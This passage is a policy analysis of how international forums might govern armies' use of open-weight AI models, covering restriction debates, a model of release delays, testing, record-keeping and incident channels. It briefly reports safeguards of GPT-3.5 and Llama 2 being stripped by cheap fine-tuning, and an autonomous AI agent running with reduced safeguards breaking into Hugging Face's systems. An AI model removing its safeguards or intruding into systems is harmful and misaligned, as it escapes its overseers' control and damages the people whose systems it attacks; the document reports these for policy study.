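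Boulanin and colleagues see risks for competition between states in both open release and restriction. Open release could narrow the gap in military AI and strengthen forces that now lag behind. Restriction could increase tension between states with and without advanced AI, and some of those left out might turn to trade measures or destabilising weapons instead. As an example, they cite a General Assembly resolution critical of export controls, which they describe as China's response to American limits on chips. The link is weaker than they suggest, because China sponsored its first resolution of that kind in 2021, before the main chip controls of October 2022.

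Whether narrowing the gap between armies does harm depends on which army catches up. Governments that support Ukraine, for example, have no reason to regret that its developers could put free vision models on drones. A rule based on the premise that narrowing the gap is harmful would have to treat the spread of military capability as bad in general, which most states without leading AI companies would reject.

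The argument about rival states is also weaker than it was in 2024, when NTIA worried that "countries of concern" would adopt American open models and save themselves the cost of training. Many of those models were then better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA conceded that the added military risk "is unknown". Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open weights, so the PLA needs American ones much less. The premise is more convincing for armed groups and smaller armies that have no other source of a comparable model.

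### Nobody can withdraw them

Critics of restriction do not dispute that copies of released weights stay in circulation, but they argue that closed models are not much safer. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a critique of American policy on commercial AI, point out that attackers can query a closed model through its ordinary interface and use the answers to recover training data or build an imitation. They conclude that arguments over publishing weights are futile. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. The same method worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model.

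These attacks reduce the difference between open and closed models but do not remove it. One attack that Khlaaf and colleagues cite recovered only a single layer of a commercial model, far less than a working copy. Distillation produces a working model, though usually a weaker one and at some expense. Once OpenAI knew about the fine-tuning attack, it could screen the examples that customers submitted or close the service, whereas Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

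Armies that use open-weight models also have to watch for corrections themselves, which the debate tends to overlook. Suppose researchers discover that a popular open detector mistakes a common type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle. A contractor that had supplied the detector would know which forces to warn and might owe them an update, but the publisher does not know who is running it. This is a good reason to put a duty on the army, even if the publisher was right to release the model.

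### Existing rules assume a supplier or a finished weapon

Most general AI codes address developers, UNIDIR's industry framework addresses companies, and the CCW's draft covers weapons. Boulanin and colleagues describe how this division arose. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons, because military AI was beyond the compact's scope, while the talks at the CCW and the REAIM summits "remained laser-focused" on AI in the military domain.

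International humanitarian law binds whoever uses a model, whether its weights are open or closed. This is the best objection to separate rules, but armies may still not know how to fulfil their duties under that law. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (July 2026) introduced scenarios about possible uses of autonomous weapons and the difficulty of complying with the law. Governments would hardly need such scenarios if the general rules answered every practical question. But most of the difficulties come from handing decisions to a machine, and would also arise with a closed model.

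The case for separate rules therefore holds for supply and release, where existing rules depend on there being a supplier or a weapon. The law already applies to military use, but it lacks the same detail for open-weight and closed models.

### The neglect of surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers focused on whether AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and so paid little attention to how armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israeli forces used in Gaza to help select and locate targets. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a general-purpose model, but treat them as a precedent because the systems combined personal data with error-prone predictions and contributed to a high civilian death toll.

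The choice of threat also shaped the remedies. If the danger is a very capable model that helps someone design a pathogen, it makes sense to set a computing-power threshold or keep the weights secret. Neither measure affects an army that uses a modest model to sort people into lists. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Khlaaf and colleagues note that almost no existing model had reached that level. The models that armed forces were then using did not have to be reported.

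This diagnosis has proved fairly accurate. The EU's code of practice does not include targeting among its default risks, although American forces reportedly used Claude, a closed model, for targeting in the war with Iran.

The proposed remedies therefore apply to commercial models in general, including closed ones. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to keep personal data out of training sets, and governments to apply their export limits on such data to models trained on it as well. They would require traceable records of the data and labour behind any AI that armed forces use. They also suggest that states consider building military models that are not based on commercial ones, while conceding that such models would still make mistakes and leak information. Only a few states could afford to build them.

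Their argument about personal data is less convincing. They fear that an enemy could use the personal information in a commercial model to find and track people. Lavender shows how dangerous personal data can be, but an army with intercepted calls and population registers would gain little from the incomplete information a language model retains from web pages. A group without an intelligence service might gain more. The demand for traceability is stronger, although it would be hard to meet with most models, open-weight or closed, because their publishers withhold the training data.

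### The case against separate rules

A rule that applied only to open-weight models would be hard to define. It would have to specify, for example, whether a model still counts as open-weight after a contractor has fine-tuned and renamed it. If using open-weight models brought extra duties, armies would have a reason to hide where their models came from. And if the duties were sensible, it would be odd to exempt closed models from them.

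Limits on publication would also favour states whose companies can train their own models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors needed for AI. He also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Both could supply their own armies under almost any restriction. This objection is much weaker against a rule on testing, which would burden a poor army only with the cost of the tests.

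Supporters of openness add that armies need to be able to inspect the models they use and keep them running without a supplier's consent. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes that when states use AI in defence, "you need to see inside it". Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base of its national language model because it wanted to own the adapted version rather than pay for "a black box".

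A civilian incident shows why independence from a supplier can matter in an emergency. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts how an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the intrusion. One incident is not enough to show which kind of model is safer overall, but a military cyber unit under attack could easily meet the same refusals. Agreeing on emergency access with its supplier beforehand might solve the problem, an option Commey also considers.

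Open weights do not make an army fully independent of foreign suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a country can adopt an open model and remain tied to foreign chips and cloud services. Its example is Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and other African countries.

Finally, if only some states imposed limits, users would turn to models from other states. The institute estimated in February 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption, and American ones for 25 to 30 per cent. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing strong models, foreign armies would probably use more Chinese ones. NTIA similarly hoped in 2024 that American open models would strengthen alliances and draw partners away from rivals' technology. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but an agreement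 that included China would avoid much of the problem.

### Where users go when access closes

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this last objection into a general theory. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he argues that restricting access to models moves the risk elsewhere when governments offer no supervised alternative. People who lose a good model still want one, so they turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation, where governments see less of what they do.

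His evidence comes mostly from neighbouring fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA processors in about seven months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both examples show that people get round bans, but neither measures what happens when developers stop publishing weights or involves an army's choice of models.

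The theory also fits armies poorly, since it assumes that restriction moves users out of places where someone could audit them. Nobody outside an army could see its use of open-weight models anyway, so restriction would not hide much. The argument about dependence still applies to armies, because a force without access to a good open model might have to accept a foreign supplier's terms.

Gomes wants openness with supervision. He proposes to move control from the weights to the chips, because only a few places make chips and nobody can copy them like files. New processors would contain secure modules that record large training runs and periodically confirm compliance with agreed rules. An international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would set standards and investigate suspicious patterns. Gomes recognises that military systems may have no network connection,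 so he proposes a licence that the chip can check offline and its owner must renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

An army would probably not accept that condition for a processor in a weapon, especially during a war. Gomes would require several parties to authorise any shutdown, and he admits that even allies might avoid chips that someone else could switch off. The nuclear comparison is also of limited help here because it leaves out the most powerful military users. The IAEA does not inspect the weapons programmes of the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

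The proposal has a second weakness when applied to military uses. Its rule on recording training runs starts at a threshold, even though Gomes criticises the EU's computing threshold because people can remove a model's safeguards with almost no computing power. An army could fine-tune a detector on 5,000 pictures using far less computing power than any threshold regulators could practically set, and it could do so on an old chip with no secure module.

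### Whom withholding a model delays

Commey analyses the question of release mathematically. When a developer withholds a model, people can still look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a foreign company to publish something similar. Withholding therefore delays different groups by different amounts. If well-funded adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open software, restriction may hurt the defenders more.

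The model gives each group a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how useful the model would be to the group, then immediate release adds, on average:

added capability at time t = q × e^(−λt)

In one of Commey's examples, adversaries take an average of six months to find a substitute for the released model, and defenders take two years. The model's usefulness, q, is 5 for the adversaries and 1 for the defenders. After one year, the adversaries have a 13.5 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, against 60.7 per cent for the defenders. Release therefore adds 5 × 0.135, or about 0.68, to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. The adversaries gain slightly more even though they would probably have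 found a substitute by then anyway. If the model were equally useful to both, the defenders would gain over four times as much as the adversaries.

Commey judges whether release is worthwhile by adding the other benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from misuse, including by casual attackers, and a one-off penalty because nobody can recall the weights. He compares four policies: controlling access to the model, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any. With his starting values, the head start ranks first, narrowly ahead of publication with safeguards, and controlled access ranks third.

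The ranking depends on numbers that nobody has measured. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 per cent of them and controlled access in 18.3 per cent. When he widened the ranges, the shares were almost equal, at 33.4 and 32.3 per cent. He stresses that these shares are not probabilities. His model also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced plan, that the groups find substitutes independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Readers also cannot simply insert the number of months by which open models trail closed ones, because an army may need much longer to put a model to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors for running Kimi K3, so many who could download it could not run it.

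For military uses, the model helps distinguish the danger posed by rival states from that posed by armed groups. A state that already has an adequate substitute gains almost nothing from another release. The PLA is nearly in this position with language models because it has DeepSeek and Qwen. An armed group with no other route to the capability gains nearly the full value of q if it has the hardware. Worries about armed groups are therefore a better reason to withhold a model's weights than rivalry between major powers.

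But the case for openness in Commey's model relies heavily on benefits to defenders, and its examples come from cybersecurity. A program that finds software flaws helps maintainers repair them as well as helping attackers break in, but a program that finds vehicles for a drone to attack offers no comparable protection to the people inside them. If release brings little defensive benefit, the case for withholding is stronger, unless civilian benefits outweigh the harm. The model's planner also knows who the adversaries are, while governments in an international forum do not agree on that.

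### Whether to publish, who may use, and how an army must test

Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together. A developer or regulator has to decide whether to publish a model. Governments and licensors decide who may use it. Armies have to decide how to test and control the models they do use. An argument can be strong on one of these and irrelevant to the others:

| Argument | Whether to publish | Who may use | How an army tests and controls |
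|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups gain capability | Main military reason to withhold | Hard to act on once anyone can download | Little bearing, as few groups would comply |
| Nobody can withdraw a copy | Reason to test before release | Makes later bans hard to enforce | Army must track faults itself |
| Humanitarian law binds the user | No bearing | No bearing | Main source of duties |
| Restriction favours states with their own models | Reason to publish | Reason against selective access | Only through the cost of tests |
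| Openness allows inspection and independence | Reason to publish | Reason for wide access | Makes more tests possible |
| Limits by some states shift users to others' models | Reason against a ban by one state | Reason against bans by one state | No bearing |
| Khlaaf and colleagues: surveillance and targeting neglected | Mainly the choice of training data | Limits on exporting models trained on personal data | Reason for traceable records, open or closed |
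| Gomes: restriction displaces risk | Reason to publish with safeguards | Control through chips | Little bearing on small models |
| Commey: withholding delays groups unequally | Central | Supports early access for defenders | No bearing |

A decision to publish a model applies to all its possible users at once, and military use is only one consideration, so separate military rules for publication make little sense. The general process should include military risks instead. Özcan and colleagues would let the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, and tests on military tasks could be part of the evidence. Boulanin and colleagues also want developers to look for security risks early, though small and medium-sized companies told them that such concerns were rarely a top priority.

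Rules on who may use a model do little once its weights are published, although they can still restrain contractors, engineers and arms exporters. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed the use of its products as weapons, yet armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. A company that gives away model files has even less control over which militaries use them than a company that sells drones.

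The case for new rules is strongest on testing and control, but those rules need not mention open weights. A downloaded model stands out because no supplier is responsible for it, but the same is true of a model that an army distilled from a closed one, or of a product whose maker has gone out of business. Governments could agree that a military that adapts a model with no responsible supplier takes on the developer's duties. It would have to keep the exact weights and training records, repeat its tests after significant changes, and watch for faults that others discover.

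Such a rule would not require a definition of openness or any limit on publication, so Egypt and India would have less reason to oppose it. A contractor's closed model would still need testing, but the army could share that work with the contractor. The rule would do almost nothing about armed groups, so a government that worries mainly about them would have to seek limits on publication, which have weaker evidence behind them and face stronger objections.

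## Which forums could take up the question, and what could they agree?

The UN General Assembly is the best existing forum for rules on how armed forces test and control the models they adapt, because its talks on military AI cover advisory software as well as weapons and no state has a veto. It is much less useful for dealing with model publishers, or for anything that needs a bargain between the United States and China. For some measures, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), direct talks between those two governments, or a new body would work better.

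### The candidates compared

The table below has a separate column for the United States and China because they are home to the main publishers and the best-documented military users of open-weight models.

| Forum | Does the mandate allow it? | Are the US and China in it? | Can one state block? | Technical expertise | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Autonomous weapons only | Both | Yes | Strong on weapons | Drafting in 2027 and 2028, then the legal form |
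| General Assembly's military AI track | Yes, but not the civilian release of models | Both, though the US skipped the 2026 exchanges | No | Thin in many delegations | Votes usually come each December |
| REAIM summits | Whatever the host proposes | Both have taken part, but neither endorsed the 2026 text | No | Good, as companies and researchers attend | Next summit |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports only, and not published software | US only | Yes | Strong on control lists | Yearly plenary, normally in December |
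| US–China dialogue | Yes, if both want it | Both, and nobody else | Either can | Depends on the delegations | Meeting due by November 2026 |
| UNIDIR's centre | Research and dialogue, no rule-making | No state membership | Nothing to block | Strong | None |
| New UN working group (proposed) | Depends on the founding resolution | Both could join | Only under a consensus rule | Could draw on Geneva's diplomats | When the Assembly votes to create it |
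| Treaty outside the CCW (proposed) | Whatever the founders choose | Probably neither | Only under a consensus rule | Could draw on the CCW's | When a government convenes talks |
| Security Council resolution (possible) | Yes, for threats to peace | Both, permanently | Any of five permanent members | Would need outside experts | Any time |
| International AI agency (proposed) | Depends on its treaty | Unknown | Depends on its treaty | Would have to recruit | None scheduled |
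| China's AI cooperation organisation (proposed) | Civilian cooperation, as first described | China, but probably not the US | Unclear | Close to Chinese publishers | Depends mainly on China |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the weakest candidate among the existing forums. Its control lists exempt published software, China is not a member, and Russia could block any change. It could still help with weapons that contain an adapted model, since its members already control exports of those weapons.

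UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security cannot make rules. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as the institute's "global, permanent platform" for the subject. The centre brings together a yearly conference, a roundtable with industry and researchers, a public database of national AI policies, and the institute's framework for companies. It could write the test methods and reporting forms that a forum of diplomats would struggle to draft, and any of the other forums could then adopt them.

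### The Assembly, REAIM or something new

REAIM and the General Assembly are about equal on most of the five tests. Both can discuss everything from drones to headquarters software, and neither lets a single state block a text. REAIM's hosts can invite companies such as Alibaba or Mistral, which is usually said to be the summits' main advantage, but the Assembly also opened its June 2026 exchanges to industry and researchers, as Bruun and colleagues note.

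The Assembly has a better chance of keeping China involved. China neither opposed nor abstained on the December 2025 resolution that set up those exchanges, but two months later it declined to endorse the REAIM text in A Coruña. This suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing prefers the UN, because the Assembly was only agreeing to hold a meeting and the summit text asked for more.

The Assembly's main weakness is its lack of expertise. Only 31 member states gave Guterres their views on military AI in 2025, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. They also think the Assembly chose Geneva for the exchanges partly because diplomats there have a decade of experience with autonomous weapons.

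Like Guterres, the expert commission that advised REAIM wants a dedicated process on military AI. It recommended a permanent multilateral dialogue and a network of specialists to share knowledge and train officials, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the June exchanges could lead to a single forum that replaces the current patchwork, but they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

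The Assembly could vote by majority to create an open-ended working group, which any member can join. Choosing how the group makes its own decisions would be harder. UN working groups on security usually aim for consensus, which would give Russia and the United States a veto that they lack in the Assembly. Supporters of consensus would say that rules on military AI have little effect without the largest military powers. But the United States stayed away from the June meeting, which could only hold discussions, so a veto might not bring it back.

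A vote seems the better choice for guidance on testing. The Pentagon has its own test organisations and a written policy on autonomous weapons. A smaller force that has just downloaded a vision model may have neither, and it would gain more from an agreed testing method. If the group wanted to restrict what companies publish, the absence of the United States would matter far more.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

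The CCW is the obvious place for rules on a weapon that contains a downloaded model, since its expert group has already worked out a definition that covers one. The group now has until 2028 to draft an instrument. By then it must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments that want clear rules on retraining and retesting could propose a few sentences there with little difficulty. Russia and the United States would have to consent, but technical guidance threatens them less than a ban would.

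Løvold concludes from the November conference that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now act elsewhere. Two precedents each followed a disappointing CCW review conference. In May 1996, states at one such conference agreed to only weak limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa fourteen months later. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in November 2006, after another review conference failed to open negotiations, and governments adopted a treaty in May 2008.

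The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that many states might join. Before the conference, Bruun and colleagues judged that most governments still preferred the CCW. The conference's weak result may have changed some minds, but many of those governments wanted the military powers to take part in negotiations and still do.

People disagree about whether such a treaty would do much good. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for years even some countries outside the treaty limited their use of mines. Russia has since laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A ban without the main military powers seems to hold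 as long as its members feel reasonably safe.

Mines are also easier to ban than models. An inspector can count mines in a depot, and a photograph of a mine in a field shows that someone broke the ban, but a drone running a downloaded detection model looks like any other drone. A treaty outside the CCW would therefore have to regulate how armies test and use such weapons, and outsiders would struggle to prove breaches. But it would bind many armies in countries without a large AI contractor, and those armies are probably the most likely to rely on published models.

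### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on two AI measures when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Because the term refers to AI in general, the channel need not be limited to the most powerful models and could cover a drone that runs a small open-weight model.

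Neither government has explained much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations, which suggests a civilian channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If a Chinese drone steered itself towards an American ship, officers would presumably use the military line rather than the AI channel. The two governments should agree on which channel to use before such an incident occurs.

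The other 191 UN members have no say in a dialogue between two states, but it is the only forum in which the governments of most leading publishers could agree to restrain them together. If one government restrained its publishers alone, users would move to the other country's models, so both have a motive for a joint rule. There is little sign that either wants one. Both promote open models, and Berkowitz's account does not mention open weights. A modest agreement on incidents is much more likely.

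### A Security Council resolution on armed groups

In April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. States must not support such groups, must make it a crime to help them, and must control the relevant materials and exports. A committee of the Council collects national reports on how they do this. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution bound all members at once, without a treaty for each to ratify.

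No government is publicly known to have proposed an equivalent for AI, but the Council has discussed AI at meetings that were not meant to reach a decision. Bruun and colleagues list formal meetings that Britain called in 2023 and the United States called in 2024, and an open debate that South Korea convened in September 2025.

A Security Council resolution like 1540 would fit open-weight models badly. Resolution 1540 relies on controlling materials such as enriched uranium, which are scarce, have known owners and leave a trace when moved. A state cannot account for copies of a file it never held. If a new resolution required states to keep capable models from armed groups, they could comply only by stopping publication of those models, and the United States or China would probably veto that.

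A narrower version could work better. The Council could require states to punish anyone who knowingly fine-tunes a model for a terrorist group's attacks, builds it into the group's weapons, or gives the group a targeting model taken from an army. These acts require a skilled person with some contact with the group, so police have someone to look for. Many countries' terrorism laws already cover such help, and a resolution would mainly press the rest to do the same. It would not restrict the publication of models, which should make it easier for France, the United States and China to accept.

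The Council would still have to decide who counts as a terrorist group. In resolution 1540 it avoided part of that argument by banning support to any non-State actor seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which hardly anyone defends. But permanent members arm some militias and would want to remain free to give them drones.

### Agencies that would start with developers

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA. Guterres said the next month that he was open to such an agency. His advisory body on AI did not recommend one in its 2024 report, preferring lighter institutions such as a scientific panel. OpenAI's proposal was aimed at systems far more capable than today's and explicitly exempted open-source models below a high capability threshold. The agency would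 therefore not cover the vision models in drones unless its founders gave it a very different mandate.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. It would have unusually good access to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights, and could ask them to test and document their models better. But a body that exists to spread Chinese technology is unlikely to ask how the PLA uses it. American companies would have little reason to follow its advice, and some other governments would suspect its motives.

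### Eleven cyber norms, eleven years on

Governments have already tried to agree on rules for software that anyone can copy. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws on those talks for lessons about military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Like open weights, hacking tools are easy to copy, hard to trace and useful to both attackers and defenders, since a program that breaks into a network can also test its defences.

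UN expert groups took up cybersecurity in 2004. In 2015 they reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and proposed eleven non-binding norms. Hurel's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* calls this a milestone. All UN members later endorsed the norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. Under one norm, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure. Under two others, which are close to the problem of open weights, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

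The norms did not prevent a cyberattack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the same day the Assembly called on its members to follow the experts' report. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. A Russian expert had helped write the norms, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

They have still been of some use. Governments that condemn an attack can point to a text that the attacker's government accepted. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom other states can contact about a cyber incident, and more than a hundred states have joined. This is of practical help because a government under attack often doesn't know whom to call.

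Progress on substance has been slow. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* recalls the same eleven norms and the possibility of adding others over time. A RUSI commentary, republished as Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026), says the report "broke little new ground" and notes that a permanent UN mechanism will continue the talks. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026. That is fewer than one in five, although states have agreed for more than a decade that the law applies.

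The record suggests that negotiators on military AI should spend less effort on general promises to stop proliferation. The norm against spreading malicious tools did not prevent a large trade in commercial spyware, and published weights are easier to get than spyware. Procedures such as contact points and fault reporting are more promising, because a government can check whether its counterpart has appointed an official or answered a message.

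### Tests and records for adapted models

A duty to test an adapted model before use is the measure with the fewest political obstacles. An army would write down what the model is for, test the exact version it plans to use, under realistic conditions, and bar its use if the error rate exceeds a set limit. It would repeat the test after any change that could affect the result. For a drone's detector, such changes include new training pictures and probably a new camera. For a headquarters assistant, the testers would also try requests outside the approved purpose, such as asking a summarising tool for a list of targets.

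Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* lists five governance questions for states to answer before they sign a contract for military AI. She also recommends that they check suppliers, make systems auditable and plan how to retire them securely. An army that downloads an open-weight model signs no contract, so it would need a different trigger for these checks. The simplest would be a rule that no unit may connect a model to an operational system until a named officer has approved the test results.

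Outsiders could check only part of this. A government could publish its procedure, as some do for legal reviews of weapons, and allies could repeat each other's tests. Few governments would show an adversary the error rate of a weapon in service. A shared set of unclassified test pictures, such as aerial views of ambulances and tractors, would at least let armies compare methods. Somebody would have to keep part of the set secret, or engineers would train their models on the answers.

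Records of origin would make the tests more useful. For each model in service, an army would keep the name and version of the base model, the training data it added, the dates of changes and the final weights. It could identify the file of weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so investigators could tell whether the army had tested the version it used.

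A government could even prove later which model it had declared without revealing the model now. It would add a long secret number to the file and give only the hash to a neutral body:

deposit = hash(weights + secret number)

After an accident, the government would give investigators the weights and the secret number, and they would recalculate the hash. If it matched, the government had not altered the file since the deposit. Without the secret number, anyone could calculate the hashes of published models and recognise an unmodified one in the register. The method can confirm only which model the army declared, and the army might have run something else. Investigators could detect that only if they recovered the weapon or had access to the computer.

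States can keep such records without a treaty. The CCW could include record-keeping in its guidance on weapons, and a new UN working group could extend the practice to decision-support software. UNIDIR's centre could write the common form. The sealed register is much less likely, because armies would have to trust both the neutral body and the states that might demand an investigation.

### Notifying incidents

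Two kinds of incident call for different channels. In the first, a system threatens another state, for example when an AI-guided drone crosses a border or follows a neutral ship. The government responsible should quickly tell the other side that it did not order this and whether more drones may do the same. The origin of the model hardly matters during the first hour. A direct military line is the best channel for such incidents, and the United States and China could agree on a short list of events that each would report.

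A hotline is of no use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. The agreement would have to require each side to reply within a set time, and regular exercises would show whether both did.

In the other kind, an army discovers a fault in a published model that many forces have adapted. Suppose its testers find that a popular detector mistakes a red crescent on a white roof for a vehicle marking. A notice would name the base model and describe the fault, and other armies could test their own versions the same day. Because the weights are public, anyone could confirm the fault without visiting the army that reported it. Such independent checks are rare in arms control.

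But armies may prefer to keep such faults secret. If the enemy's drones use the same detector, a pattern that blinds it is valuable, and reporting it would give up that advantage. Intelligence agencies face the same choice with software flaws and keep some of them secret. Governments might accept a limited duty to report faults that endanger protected people and objects, such as medics and hospitals, since no force should want its enemy's weapons to mistake a hospital for a target. A wider duty would probably produce very few reports.

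A UN directory of contact points for military AI, modelled on the one for cyber incidents, could carry these notices. Guterres also encouraged states to develop regional confidence-building measures, which would most benefit neighbours with a history of border incidents.

### The RSIS proposal for reports of suspicious use

RSIS wants REAIM and similar platforms to set up early-warning systems to detect suspicious military uses of open-source tools, and to encourage governments to be open about their own AI projects. It proposes starting with REAIM because governments, companies and researchers all attend. It does not say who would collect the reports or what would make a use suspicious.

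The second omission is serious because military use of a downloaded model is usually lawful, and the licence often permits it. If every PLA tender that names DeepSeek counted as suspicious, NVIDIA's supply of Nemotron to the Pentagon would too, and rivals would use the reports to accuse one another. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *Challenges to International Norm Development for AI in the Military Domain*, list the difficulty of identifying military uses among the general obstacles to agreement. A workable scheme would need a narrower category, such as use by an armed group, by a force under a UN arms embargo, or in an attack that appears to have broken the law.

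Automatic detection of downloads would not get far. Suppose a website checks a million downloads a month and 100 are for armed groups. Its software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

share of alerts that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Investigators would have to check more than a hundred alerts to find one real case. These figures are optimistic, because a careful group would use an ordinary account or get the file from someone else.

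People who read documents and examine wreckage have done better. Reuters and CSET found the Chinese cases in papers, patents and tenders, and Ukrainian intelligence examined the V2U drone. REAIM's members could pay an independent group to gather such findings in one public register and grade the evidence. Campaigners did this for landmines with the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report that named users and gave accused governments a chance to answer. The PLA might respond to a register by posting fewer tenders, so the register would need sources other than procurement records.

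RSIS also urges Southeast Asian governments to work together on the subject. The defence ministers of ASEAN, the region's main organisation, issued their first joint statement on military AI in early 2025. A regional exchange about armed groups could be easier to start than a global one, since the members share borders and face some of the same insurgents and smugglers. The exchange could not easily deal with Chinese or American military use, because several members depend on one or both.

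### A pledge on nuclear command

A promise to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons would cover both open and closed models, and it already has considerable support. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over such decisions, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. REAIM's expert commission recommended that all states make such a promise.

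Even so, those three governments voted against the Assembly's resolution on the subject in December 2025, as did Russia. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, which is wider than control over the decision to fire. If a force adapted an open-weight model to summarise radar warnings for its commanders, a person would still decide whether to fire, so the model would meet Biden and Xi's formula. But its summaries could mislead the people deciding, and whether it met the Assembly's demand would depend on how closely someone oversaw it. The nuclear powers may have objected to this breadth, or to the Assembly telling them how to run their forces.

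Nobody could verify either promise, because no nuclear power will let foreigners inspect its command network. The pledge might still help officers who want to refuse a risky system, and a leader who broke it would have to mislead his own officials as well as other governments. Trump and Xi would give up almost nothing by repeating the 2024 formula in their dialogue. Britain, France and Russia could then join, and the five governments could discuss software that only advises, where the risk from adapted models is greater.

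### Duties on publishers

RSIS wants the developers of open models to add safeguards against military misuse, and cites Llama Guard and BLOOM as examples. Llama Guard is a model that Meta published to detect harmful requests and answers. RSIS describes such safeguards as embedded in open models, but Llama Guard is a separate program, and an army can run Llama without it. BLOOM is a language model that an international group of researchers released with usage restrictions. These restrictions depend on enforcement, as Meta's ban on military use did.

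Other duties would still work after a model is downloaded because they do not depend on controlling the user. A company could test its model on military tasks and publish the errors, post the hashes of its official files so that armies can recognise tampered copies, and keep an address for reports of faults. When it confirmed a fault, it would publish a public notice. Outsiders could check most of this by running the weights. The cost to a company the size of Alibaba would be small, though a university group might need help.

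The tests themselves carry some risk, because an armed group could use a public score for target recognition to choose which model to download. Publishers should therefore probably report failures in some detail but withhold rankings of military performance. They could share the withheld results with defence ministries or UNIDIR.

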